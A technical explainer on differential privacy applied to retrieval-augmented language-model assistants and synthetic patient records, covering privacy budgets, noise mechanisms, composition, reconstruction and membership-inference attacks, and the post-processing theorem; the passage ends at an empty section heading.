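# Differential privacy and the reuse of synthetic records written by language models

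## What does differential privacy promise about a person's record?

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on personal data. A procedure satisfies it if any given output is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the input. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the idea under the name ε-indistinguishability. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists Apple, Google, Meta, LinkedIn and the US Census Bureau among its later users. In machine learning, developers at first applied it mostly while training a model. In a newer approach, a generative model writes artificial records under differential privacy for people to use in place of the real ones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys this approach.

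A hospital with notes on 10,000 patients might want an assistant that uses a language model to answer doctors' and researchers' questions from those notes. The usual way to build one is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches the notes for the passages most relevant to the question, adds them to the language model's prompt, and has the model write an answer from them. The model doesn't need retraining, and the assistant can use a new note as soon as a doctor adds it.

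The privacy problem arises because the search results are pasted word for word into the model's prompt, and developers want answers that stick closely to those passages. If only one patient in the hospital takes a certain rare drug, a question about the drug's side effects will retrieve that patient's story. Instructing the model not to disclose personal details may help, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much the model reveals.

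Removing names from the notes first may not be enough to hide whose they are. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees released their hospital records without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Six people on it shared Governor William Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney used these details to find his hospital records and, as Fioretto and colleagues recount, sent them to him. A doctor's free-text note usually contains many more identifying details than a sex, a birth date and a ZIP code.

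### The definition

A *mechanism* is a randomised procedure that reads the private records and produces an output, such as a count, a trained model or a set of artificial notes. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains why the randomness is necessary. If a procedure uses no randomness and gives different outputs on some two datasets, then changing one dataset into the other a row at a time must change the output at some step. So there are two datasets that differ in a single row and produce different outputs. An observer who knows the data is one of those two can work out the row from the output.

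Two datasets are *neighbouring datasets* if they differ in one *privacy unit*, such as a single note or everything the hospital holds on one patient. Some authors let neighbours differ by adding or removing a unit, others by swapping one unit for another. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee with the same parameters is roughly twice as strong under swapping. Anyone comparing two published guarantees therefore has to check which convention each one uses.

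Now the definition itself. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For any outcome, such as the released notes mentioning Huntington's disease, the probability when Mrs Hall's record is in the input is at most e^ε times the probability when it is missing, plus δ. The condition covers every pair of neighbours in both orders, so her record cannot make an outcome much less likely either. Together, ε and δ are the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean more privacy. For small ε, e^ε is about 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 lets the probabilities differ by roughly 10%. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

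Any useful analysis must leak some information about the people in its data. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for readers without the mathematics. If the output had to stay exactly the same without John's data, the analysis would have to ignore his data. Applying the same requirement to everyone in the survey would leave the analysis with no data to use. Differential privacy therefore allows some leakage, and ε measures how much.

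The inequality compares probabilities over all the runs a mechanism might make, so it constrains the procedure and does not classify individual outputs as private or leaky. Nissim and colleagues illustrate this with Anne, who works at a high school and wants to publish a "representative" grade average of 3.5 for the ninth grade. If she got this harmless-looking figure by taking the grades of the student who comes first in the alphabet, it discloses that student's grades exactly. She could instead combine the most common first name, the most common surname and the average grade, and announce that "John Smith" has a 3.1. If a real John Smith joins the class a week later, Anne has revealed nothing about him, because his records were not used to produce the figure.

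To determine whether a hospital has protected its patients, a privacy officer has to look at how it made its artificial patient notes. An officer who reads a thousand of the notes and finds nothing alarming has learned little about whether patients are protected, and a note that happens to match a real patient doesn't prove a leak.

### What ε and δ allow

The blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* translates ε into a limit on what an attacker can come to believe. The strongest attacker knows every record in the dataset except possibly the target's, and wants to know whether the target's is there too. After seeing the output, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to multiply their starting odds that the target is in the data by the probability of that output with the target's record included, divided by its probability with the record left out. When δ is 0, differential privacy caps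 this ratio at e^ε. An attacker who starts with a belief of 50%, or odds of one to one, can therefore reach odds of at most e^ε to one, which is a belief of e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.995% at ε = 10.

The same formula gives a ceiling for other starting beliefs:

| Belief before seeing the output | Ceiling at ε = 0.1 | Ceiling at ε = 1 | Ceiling at ε = 5 | Ceiling at ε = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
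| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 94.3% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60.0% | 99.6% |

At ε = 10, someone who was 99% sure that the target was absent could become almost certain that the target was present. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues describe values below 10 as reasonable in practice and values below 1 as strong, whereas Nissim and colleagues suggested values between 1/1000 and 1. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the table shows the worst case. A real attacker often has only the released output, not everyone else's medical records. But at ε = 10, Mrs Hall's protection comes mostly from the attacker's ignorance, which no theorem guarantees. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone releasing data at such large values also test it with actual attacks.

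δ is an allowance of another kind. Consider a procedure that goes through the hospital's 10,000 records and publishes each one, in full, with probability 0.001. On average ten patients find their notes on the internet. The procedure is nevertheless (0, 0.001)-differentially private, with the best ε there is. Mrs Hall's record affects the output only in runs that happen to pick it, and 999 runs in 1,000 do not. Adding or removing her record therefore shifts the probability of any outcome by at most 0.001, which is precisely what the δ term permits. Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, uses almost the same procedure to show what the definition tolerates. In the 2006 paper Dwork and colleagues had no δ in their main definition, and they gave a similar example, a procedure that publishes one record at random, to explain why they wanted the stricter condition.

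So δ has to be well below one divided by the number of records, and Dwork and Roth call values around that size "very dangerous". Ponomareva and colleagues give 1/n^1.1 as an example of ordinary practice, where n is the number of units in the data. For 10,000 patients this is about 0.00004. Even at that δ, the publishing procedure would have about a one in three chance of exposing somebody.

Relying on (ε, δ) is still defensible because nobody uses a procedure that now and then prints a patient's file. Canonne examines the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities with and without the person's record, and how it behaves when it exceeds ε. In the mechanisms people use, it tends to exceed ε only slightly, and a large excess is far less likely than a small one. The pair (ε, δ) alone doesn't distinguish these mechanisms from the kind that prints a file,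 so a careful buyer asks which mechanism was used.

### Notes or patients

A differential privacy guarantee can fail to protect a person if the privacy unit is smaller than that person's full record. A patient with a chronic illness may have a dozen notes. If the hospital uses the note as its unit, the guarantee covers one note at a time, and a fact that appears in all twelve gets much weaker protection. Dwork and Roth give the general conversion: a mechanism that is (ε, δ)-differentially private for one unit is (kε, k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ)-differentially private for a group of k. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for one note, the values for twelve notes are ε = 12 and δ ≈ 7. Because a probability can't exceed 1, a δ of 7 gives this patient no formal protection.

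The general conversion gives a pessimistic bound, and analyzing the particular mechanism may give a tighter one. It is still safer to use the patient as the unit from the start, and Ponomareva and colleagues recommend units at least that large wherever possible. This makes useful results harder to get, because the mechanism has to hide a bigger change.

Even when the guarantee covers all of a person's records, it depends on those records being grouped correctly. Someone who registered twice counts as two people, so an ε of 1 becomes an ε of 2 for that person. Information about one person can also appear in another person's file. A mother's notes may mention her son's epilepsy, and deleting everything under the son's name would not remove that mention. If the fact appears in only a few files, group privacy still gives some protection, but less than the stated privacy parameters suggest.

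### Three ways to add the noise

Differential privacy is a condition that a procedure can meet. The standard building blocks for such procedures all depend on *sensitivity*, the most that one privacy unit can change the quantity the hospital wants to release. The number of patients with diabetes has a sensitivity of 1, because adding or removing one patient changes it by at most 1.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has exponential tails on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. Shifting the distribution by the sensitivity changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε at any point, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 0. For the diabetes count at ε = 1, the noisy answer is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, whether the hospital has 1,000 patients or a million. Dwork and Roth give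 a larger example, counting how many people in the 2010 US census had each of 10,000 first names. Each person has one first name and so affects only one count. At ε = 1, there is a 95% chance that all 10,000 noisy counts are within about 12 of the true ones.

The Gaussian mechanism adds bell-curve noise whose standard deviation is the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, a formula that holds for ε below 1. The mechanism needs a δ above zero, but it can require less noise than the Laplace mechanism when the output has many numbers. This is because it measures sensitivity as the straight-line length of the change, while the Laplace mechanism adds up the sizes of the individual changes. If a patient can shift each of 100 counts by one, the sensitivity is 100 for Laplace noise but only 10 for Gaussian noise. The Gaussian mechanism is the usual choice for training neural networks, which releases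 very long lists of numbers.

When the output is not a number, the exponential mechanism can pick one option from a fixed list, each with probability proportional to exp(ε × score / (2 × sensitivity)), where the score measures how well the option fits the private data. Suppose the hospital wants to name the more common of two diagnoses at ε = 1, and scores each by its number of patients. If one leads by 20 patients, the mechanism names the wrong one less than once in 10,000 runs. If it leads by two, the mechanism names the wrong one 27% of the time. The choice has to be more random when the counts are close, because one patient's record could then change which diagnosis leads. The mechanism is useful for text because choosing the next word also means picking from a list, the vocabulary.

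### What the guarantee leaves open

The inequality holds whatever an observer knows, because its probabilities come only from the mechanism's own random draws. It applies equally to someone with no background knowledge, someone with a voter roll, and someone twenty years from now with databases that do not exist yet. Combining the output with other sources, as Sweeney did, therefore reveals hardly more about Mrs Hall than it would if she had never been a patient.

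Differential privacy limits the added risk a person takes on when her record is included, but it doesn't protect her from what a study would find without her. Nissim and colleagues give the example of Gertrude, who is 65 and pays $1,000 a year for life insurance. A medical study finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. Gertrude drinks coffee, so her insurer doubles its estimate of her chance of dying within the year, from 1% to 2%, and doubles her premium to $2,000. It would have done so whether or not she was in the study. If she did take part, the researchers' tests might put her own chance at 50%, and an insurer that saw those results could raise her premium above $50,000. If the researchers release only a differentially private summary with ε = 0.01, the insurer's estimate can rise from 2% to at most 2.02%, which would add at most $20 to her premium.

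Differential privacy limits what an analysis can reveal because a person's record was included, but it doesn't prevent people from applying general findings to that person. Researchers analyse medical records to learn, for example, that coffee drinkers have more strokes, and a definition that forbade such findings would forbid the research. The hospital's assistant may likewise report that a certain drug often causes confusion in patients over seventy. The guarantee still holds if a neighbour who has seen the drug's packet on Mrs Hall's kitchen table uses that report to draw a conclusion about her.

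Differential privacy also does not protect the original notes in storage. Near and Darais (2023) warn that a breach of the raw data nullifies any guarantee that came with the release. Their warning appears in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST.

### Artificial does not mean private

The hospital could add noise to every answer its assistant gives, but each answer would use up some of the privacy budget, because privacy losses add up (composition). It could instead write *synthetic records*, artificial notes that resemble the real ones, and let the assistant search those. If a differentially private mechanism wrote them, any later computation on them would cause no further privacy loss (post-processing).

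Ponomareva and colleagues describe the belief that synthetic data is inherently private as a common and dangerous misconception. Generative models memorise parts of their training data and can reproduce them, so an attacker who searches a hospital's synthetic notes may find near-copies of real ones. The hospital can avoid this risk to its own patients by having a general-purpose model invent notes without access to the real ones. Those notes may look plausible but miss what is particular to the hospital's patients, and this is hard to check without the real data.

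Suppose the hospital does use the real notes, and asks a language model to rewrite each one with a new name, age and tone. Every sentence in the result is artificial, but if Mrs Hall is the only patient with a certain rare disease, a rewritten note about that disease is very likely to appear when her record is in the input and very unlikely to appear when it is not. The ratio between those two probabilities is too large for any small ε and δ to allow, so the procedure fails the definition even if nobody traces the note back to her.

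## Why does every question put to the original records use up privacy?

Suppose the hospital's assistant answers questions from the real notes and adds fresh noise to every answer. Someone asks how many patients have diabetes, and the system adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the true count, which gives ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, so one answer leaves doubt about whether the count is 812 or 813. Now the same person asks 1,000 times and averages the answers. The independent errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √1,000, from 1.4 to about 0.045. The true count is a whole number, so rounding the average gives it exactly. If the person does this again the day after Mrs Hall registers, the two counts will match if she doesn't have diabetes and differ by one if she does.

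Storing the first noisy answer and returning it whenever the question is repeated is not enough, because there are many ways to ask for the same number. Someone can ask for the men and the women separately, or for the patients under and over fifty, and add up the answers. Dwork and Roth describe a more difficult case, in which someone asks how many patients have the sickle cell trait and then how many patients not named X have it. Both questions are about large groups, yet subtracting one answer from the other gives X's status. The hospital could refuse questions that are dangerous in combination, but a refusal can itself disclose something. Checking for such combinations may also take too much computation. The hospital's doctors will ask in English, and for a rich enough query language there may be no algorithm that can do the check.

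### Rebuilding the records from the answers

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim devised an attack that shows how much slightly wrong answers can reveal. Work on this attack eventually led to differential privacy. In Dwork and Roth's version, each of n patients has one secret bit, say 1 for HIV-positive and 0 for negative. The attacker can ask how many 1s are in any group of patients and gets an answer that is off by at most E.

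The attacker asks about every possible group, then goes through every possible list of n bits and crosses out any list whose total for some group differs from the answer by more than E. The true list always remains, because no answer is off by more than E. Suppose another list also remains, and consider the patients whose true bit is 0. The answer for that group was within E of zero, and the remaining list's total for the group is within E of the answer, so the list has at most 2E wrong bits there. The same argument gives at most 2E wrong bits among the patients whose true bit is 1, so any remaining list is wrong about at most 4E patients. With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 25, the attacker gets at least 99% of the bits right.

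Nobody can ask about all 2^10,000 groups, but an efficient attack needs only n questions if every error is well below √n. Ordinary sampling error is roughly √n, and researchers would like the noise added for privacy to be smaller than that. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar later showed that an attacker can still rebuild almost everything when 23.9% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, as long as the errors in the rest are well below √n.

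The Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, as Dwork and Roth call it, is that too many answers that are too accurate will destroy privacy "in a spectacular way". The law applies to every method of protecting data, including differential privacy. A hospital that answers from its original records therefore has to limit either the number of answers or their accuracy. It can use the composition theorems to calculate how much accuracy it has to give up to answer more questions at the same level of privacy.

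### Three ways to add up the loss

*Basic composition* is plain addition. If k mechanisms read the same records and the i-th is (ε_i, δ_i)-differentially private, then all their outputs together are (Σε_i, Σδ_i)-differentially private. When every δ is 0 the proof takes two lines. The probability of seeing a particular pair of answers is the product of two probabilities. Removing Mrs Hall's record changes the first by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). For 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1 each:

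1,000 × 0.1 = 100

A total privacy loss of 100 is a very pessimistic figure for 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1 each. The leakiest mechanism that ε = 0.1 permits, when asked whether Mrs Hall is a patient, gives the true answer with probability 52.5% and the false one otherwise. Each true answer raises the privacy loss by 0.1, and each false one lowers it by 0.1. Over 1,000 answers the attacker can expect about 525 true and 475 false, for a net loss of 50 × 0.1 = 5, give or take about 3. The loss would reach 100 only if all 1,000 answers were true, which has a probability of about 10^−280.

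*Advanced composition* lets the hospital ignore such freak runs in exchange for a small extra δ′. If each of k mechanisms is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the whole series is (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, where

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The second term bounds the average loss, which builds up steadily with each answer. The first is an allowance for bad luck, and it grows only with the square root of k because the random ups and downs partly cancel. With δ′ = 10^−6, ln(1/δ′) is 13.8, and the example gives

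0.1 × √(2 × 1,000 × 13.8) + 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.105 = 16.6 + 10.5 ≈ 27

The third method keeps the running total in a different unit. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, defined *zero-concentrated differential privacy* (zCDP), which has a single parameter ρ. Formally, a quantity called the Rényi divergence of order α, which measures how far apart the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets are, must be at most ρα for every α above 1. Roughly, the privacy loss has to be no worse than a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, which is the loss that Gaussian noise produces. The ρ values of successive answers add. Any ε-differentially private mechanism has a ρ of at most ε²/2, and at the end the total converts back with the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For the same 1,000 answers and δ = 10^−6:

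ρ = 1,000 × 0.1² / 2 = 5

ε = 5 + 2√(5 × 13.8) = 5 + 16.6 ≈ 22

The allowance for luck is still 16.6. The total under zCDP is lower only because zCDP puts the average loss at 5, the figure from the true-or-false example, while advanced composition puts it at 10.5.

An ε of 22 still gives no useful protection. Suppose the hospital instead limits the total to ε = 1 and publishes 1,000 counts. Under basic composition, each count needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400. Under either of the other two methods it needs about 240, and Gaussian noise with zCDP reduces that to about 170. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, noise of 1,400 makes nearly every count useless, while noise of 170 is too large for rare diagnoses but leaves the counts of common ones usable.

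All three rules hold when the questioner chooses each question in the light of earlier answers. The next mechanism draws fresh noise whatever those answers were, so the bound on its loss is the same for every possible history. Dwork and Roth also let the adversary choose the databases, so the theorem covers separate databases that hold information on the same person. In their example, Bob is in 10,000 differentially private databases over his lifetime, and their owners don't coordinate. For his total loss to stay below 1 with near certainty, each database would have to keep its ε to about 1/800. Mrs Hall's pharmacy and insurer add to the same total as her hospital, and nobody keeps track of it.

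### Putting the noise into a written answer

An assistant's answer is text, so there is no single number to add noise to. But a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and the exponential mechanism can make each choice private. Grislain (2024), in *RAG with Differential Privacy*, built a complete question-answering system this way, assuming that each document belongs to exactly one person.

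An ordinary search returns the k most relevant documents, so adding Mrs Hall's note can push somebody else's off the list. Grislain's system avoids this by taking every document above a similarity threshold. It chooses the threshold with the exponential mechanism, which scores each candidate by how close the number of documents above it comes to k. Adding or removing one document changes that number by at most 1, so the choice uses up little privacy. Once the threshold is set, Mrs Hall's note doesn't affect which other notes are included.

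The system then writes a separate prompt for each selected document, containing only the question and that document. The language model produces probabilities for the next token from each of these prompts, and from an additional prompt that contains only public text. If 100 notes are selected, Mrs Hall's note can influence one of the 100 predictions made from them.

A single extreme prediction could still outweigh the rest, so the system converts each prediction into scores and clips them, scaling them down where necessary to keep them all between −C and C. For every token in the vocabulary, it adds up the clipped scores and a weighted contribution from the public prompt. It then draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(ε × total / 2C), appends it to all the prompts, and repeats until the answer is finished.

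This needs many documents. Suppose ε = 0.1 per token, and every document gives the right token the top score C and a rival token the bottom score −C. Each document then multiplies the right token's advantage over that rival by e^0.1. Twenty documents give an advantage of about 7 to 1, which is far too small against 50,000 rivals. A hundred documents give about 22,000 to 1, and the public prompt can help by making most of the rivals implausible.

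Grislain's test used about 5,000 artificial patient records about made-up diseases, so that the language model could not already know the answers. With ε of about 5 per answer, accuracy became reasonable once at least 100 documents contained the same piece of information. A disease with three patients will hardly ever appear in an answer, as the guarantee requires. The test's δ of 0.001 is loose, at five times one divided by the number of records. This is less worrying than it would be elsewhere, because each step of the mechanism has a δ of 0 and the 0.001 enters only when the losses are added up.

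The privacy loss from an answer is the loss from the search plus the loss from every token. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) derives the same kind of sum for ordinary random sampling from a language model. If one record can change the model's raw score for any token by at most Δ, then sampling at temperature T adds a privacy loss of at most 2Δ/T per token, or 2ΔL/T for an answer of L tokens. This bound grows in proportion to the length of the answer. Grislain advises asking questions with short answers.

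### Paying only for the words that need the notes

Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, first tried a simpler scheme that limited the length of answers. They divided the retrieved documents at random among 30 to 50 copies of the language model, which they call voters. Each voter proposed a next token, and a noisy vote chose among the proposals. Every token used up some of the privacy budget, so with 2 per token and 10 in total, an answer stopped after five tokens. In their example, the system was asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, and it wrote "The Great Gatsby is a" but ran out of budget before it got to "novel".

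The model didn't need a private document to write any of those five words, since any language model can continue "The Great" when the question has just mentioned Gatsby. So in the improved system, the model first proposes the next token without seeing any documents. The system counts how many voters agree, adds noise to the count, and compares it with a noisy threshold set at half the voters. If the noisy count is above the threshold, the system adds the proposed token to the answer. Otherwise the voters choose the token in a private vote.

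With the *sparse vector technique*, which Dwork and Roth describe in general form, a run of agreements between the voters and the model uses up no more privacy than a single agreement. One record can change each count by at most 1, and the system draws the noise on the threshold once and keeps it for the whole run. Shifting that one random number by 1 would hide the record's effect on every agreement in the run. When the voters disagree with the model, the system uses up more privacy and draws a new threshold.

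The improved system, using OPT, a small language model with 1.3 billion parameters, got 57% of a set of trivia questions right at ε = 10 per answer, against 49% for the simple vote. At ε = 5 the figures were 48% and 40%. The improved system mostly needed an ε of 10 or more to beat the same model with no documents. Every test question had at least 20 relevant documents, which many questions in a hospital would not. On the other hand, the "private" documents were Wikipedia articles, which language models have usually trained on, so the model with no documents probably did better than it would on questions about real patient notes.

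### From one answer to a year of them

Both of those budgets cover a single answer. Basic composition adds the ε values, so 100 answers at ε = 10 each have a total bound of 1,000. An assistant that answers thirty questions a day at ε = 5 each would have a bound of about 55,000 after a year.

More advanced composition rules help little here. In *From One Query to Many*, a survey of privacy accounting in retrieval systems, Zhang (2026) points out that advanced composition becomes worse than simple addition once ε reaches ln 2, about 0.69, because the average-loss term alone is then at least kε. Zhang also calculates the best bound that holds for every mechanism, again for 100 answers and δ = 10^−6. It is about 83.5 instead of 100 at ε = 1 per answer, and 199.6 instead of 200 at ε = 2. From ε = 3, the reduction is below 0.1%. The leaky mechanism that answers questions about Mrs Hall shows why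 the reduction shrinks. At ε = 0.1, its false answers are nearly as common as its true ones and mostly cancel them. At ε = 5, it gives the true answer 99.3% of the time, so the false answers cancel very little. A closer analysis of how a particular system picks its tokens might give a smaller total, but Zhang found no paper on a per-answer system that states a bound for a whole series of questions.

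### Slowing the growth

In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Flemings and colleagues (2026) describe DP-KSA, a system whose privacy loss doesn't depend on the length of its answer. It retrieves 80 documents, has the language model answer the question from each one separately, and counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word. It then ranks the words by count and looks for a clear gap, for instance between the 20th and 21st most common words. Changing one document changes one answer, which can move each word's count by at most 1 and the gap by at most 2. If the gap is larger than 2, any neighbouring dataset would give the same top words, so the system can release them exactly. The system adds noise both when it chooses where to look for the gap and when it checks the gap's size. The model then writes its final answer from only the question and the released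 words, so the answer can be any length without using the documents again.

On a benchmark of real search questions, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 21.67 for word overlap with the correct answers when it had no documents, 22.55 with keywords released at ε = 2, and 25.18 at ε = 8. At ε = 1 the keywords generally didn't help. The gain is modest, even though most of the benchmark's correct answers are only one to four tokens long, which suits a method that releases keywords. A doctor who wants to know how a drug's side effects develop over several months needs a longer answer, and each new question still uses up as much privacy as the last.

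*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) saves privacy budget in a riskier way. It adds extra noise only to the tokens it rates as risky, and its relaxed accounting counts only their privacy loss. The other tokens get no protection, although the model still computes them with the private documents in its prompt, so the smaller ε is not a guarantee for the whole answer. Koga and colleagues also skip tokens, but the skipped tokens come from a model that has not seen the documents, and the test for skipping is itself private.

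*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) slows the growth of privacy loss over many questions by giving each document its own privacy budget. Each question uses ε_q from the budget of every document above a fixed relevance threshold, and a document with less than ε_q left is excluded from all later searches. If each document's budget covers M such uses, the total privacy loss for any number of questions is M × ε_q. The accounting works because whether a document passes a fixed threshold depends on that document alone.

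With M = 1 and ε = 10, their system answered 100 questions and in most cases did better than a model without documents. When every question counted against every document, doing as well took a total ε of more than 1,000. They also tried searching only a random sample of the documents for each question, which reduces the privacy loss per answer. But if a question has 50 relevant documents, a one-in-ten sample includes only about five of them, and this version did worse than the model without documents.

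A second version of the system sets a new threshold for each question. It starts with the most relevant documents and works down, keeping a noisy running count, and stops when the count reaches roughly the target number. Only the documents it has counted use up any of their privacy budget. On linked questions about the same people and places, this raised the share of retrieved documents that were among the 50 most relevant from 17.6% to 40.7%.

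Per-document budgets make documents unavailable as they are used. Zhang, who worked on both this system and the one by Koga and colleagues, calculates that when M = 1, a document relevant to one question in a hundred has an even chance of being gone after about seventy questions. If it is relevant to one in four, that takes fewer than three. In a hospital where doctors keep asking about the same few conditions, the most useful notes would go first. Each budget also covers a document, not a patient, so a total of 10 per document becomes a bound of 120 for someone with twelve notes.

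Both research groups also attacked their own systems with *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record is in the private data. They report the chance that the attack ranks a record from the data above one from outside it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacks scored 0.61 to 0.66 without protection and 0.45 to 0.53 at ε = 10. The drop is encouraging, but the attacks were weak even without protection. Zhang points out that a guarantee of ε = 10 would allow a score of 0.99995, so the low scores are evidence about these mechanisms on these documents and do not follow from the guarantee. Koga and colleagues asked their system only one question per targeted record, which can't show what thirty would reveal. Wu and colleagues did ask thirty, and their privacy budget covers all of them. If a system instead uses ε = 10 for each answer, the bound after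 thirty questions is ε = 300.

Wu and colleagues note that if someone repeatedly asks their system the same question, only the first answer may be good, because producing it uses up the privacy budgets of the relevant documents. They suggest keeping earlier answers and letting the system search them as extra documents. This uses no additional privacy budget, since those answers are already differentially private.

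## Why can released synthetic records be queried without limit at no further cost?

People can search the assistant's earlier answers without further privacy loss, and the same reasoning applies to a whole collection of synthetic notes. If a mechanism writes the collection at ε = 1, people can search it, train models on it and query it for years, and the total ε stays at 1. This follows from the *post-processing theorem*.

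### The theorem and its proof

Let M be an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism, and let f be any procedure, random or not, that takes M's output and has no other access to the private records. Then running M and passing its output to f is also differentially private, with the same ε and δ. In the hospital, M writes the synthetic notes, and f is everything done with them afterwards, including the search and the language model that words the answer.

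Dwork and Roth begin their proof with an f that uses no randomness. Suppose a curious neighbour wants to know whether the assistant's answer will mention Huntington's disease, and let S be the set of answers that do. Each possible collection of synthetic notes leads to exactly one answer. Let T be the set of all collections that lead to an answer in S, which mathematicians call the preimage of S. The answer is in S exactly when the released collection is in T, so for any neighbouring datasets D and D′:

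Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T]

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The middle step is the definition of differential privacy applied to the set T. The definition covers every set of outputs, so it covers T even if T is too strange for anyone to describe.

A language model usually picks its words at random, so the same notes and the same question can produce different answers. To handle this, imagine drawing all the random numbers the model will need before it starts, as one long list r. With r fixed, the model is a deterministic function f_r, and the inequality above holds for it. The randomised f is a mixture of these functions, in which f_r has some weight p_r:

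Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Σ p_r · Pr[f_r(M(D)) ∈ S]

≤ Σ p_r · (e^ε · Pr[f_r(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ)

= e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

The weights add up to 1, so averaging leaves δ as it was.

In the lecture notes *Properties of Differential Privacy*, Wu (2021) gets the same result by attaching r to the released notes. The pair is exactly as private as the released notes alone, because r does not depend on any patient's data, and f is then a deterministic function of the pair. The hospital could therefore publish the random numbers its assistant used, but it must not publish those used inside M, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it.

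### Why a privacy definition needs this property

Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026) argue in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* that a privacy guarantee is not real if an attacker can weaken it just by rearranging the published output. They point to a plausible definition that fails this test.

People often describe (ε, δ) as "ε, except with probability δ". *Probabilistic differential privacy* makes that description the definition by requiring the privacy loss to stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Räisä and colleagues cite a counterexample by Meiser, a mechanism with four possible outputs. We can illustrate such a case with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.69, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of 2.

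| Output | Probability with Mrs Hall's record | Probability without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 60% |
| D | 0% | 10% |

Only results A and D exceed the factor of 2, and neither has a probability above 10%, so the mechanism meets the probabilistic definition. If someone then copies out the result but writes "A or B" whenever it is either one, that message has a probability of 70% with Mrs Hall's record and 30% without it, a ratio of 2.33. The ratio is now too large in 70% of runs instead of 10%, so the definition no longer holds, even though the copyist only removed information.

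Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy still holds after A and B are merged. It allows the set containing A and B a probability of up to 2 × 30% + 10% = 70%, which is exactly the mechanism's probability of producing one of them. The definition already limits the probability of every set of outputs, so merging outputs can't break the guarantee.

This matters in practice when an organisation wants to start with very noisy synthetic data and raise ε until the data is accurate enough, rather than fix ε in advance. Räisä and colleagues prove that one definition proposed for this approach has the same flaw as probabilistic differential privacy, and they develop a replacement, based on the Rényi divergence, that doesn't. They tested the replacement on a standard table of personal records. They generated synthetic data at up to seven privacy levels, trained a classifier on each version, and stopped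 when the classifier was accurate enough on held-out real records. This approximately met the accuracy target while keeping ε low. The accuracy checks also had to be private because they used private records.

### What the later computation may do

The proof requires that f depend on the private records only through M's output and that its own randomness be independent of those records. If the assistant also opened Mrs Hall's real file before answering, removing her record would change f itself, and the two ends of the inequality would describe different functions. The hospital would then have read the records twice and would have to add up the privacy losses by composition.

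The requirement that the randomness be independent is easier to violate by accident. A programmer might start the assistant's random number generator from a checksum of the patient database, a short code that changes whenever any record does. The weights p_r would then differ between D and D′, and the averaging step would fail.

A generator can write any number of records with no further privacy loss if the noise is added while it learns from the real ones. A hospital could instead train a generator with no privacy protection and add noise to each record it writes. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, point out that the loss would then grow with the number of records, because each one is a new release from a model that isn't private. They know of no successful application of this approach.

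The proof holds however much computing power f uses, even on future machines, because it uses the set T without anyone having to work out which collections belong to it. Most encryption, by contrast, is secure only as long as certain calculations remain infeasible.

It also assumes no limit on what an attacker knows, because f may use any outside information, such as a voter roll or a neighbour's gossip about Mrs Hall.

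The number of questions doesn't matter either, nor does the way people choose them. Suppose a thousand people ask a million questions about the synthetic notes, compare answers, and base each new question on earlier ones. Let f be the procedure that produces the entire transcript. Because f gets information about the patients' records only from the released collection, one application of the theorem covers all million answers.

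A working system can break these conditions in ways that are easy to overlook, for instance when developers improve the synthetic notes by comparing them with the real ones. A language model that was trained on the same real notes is a harder case.

### One table and a million questions

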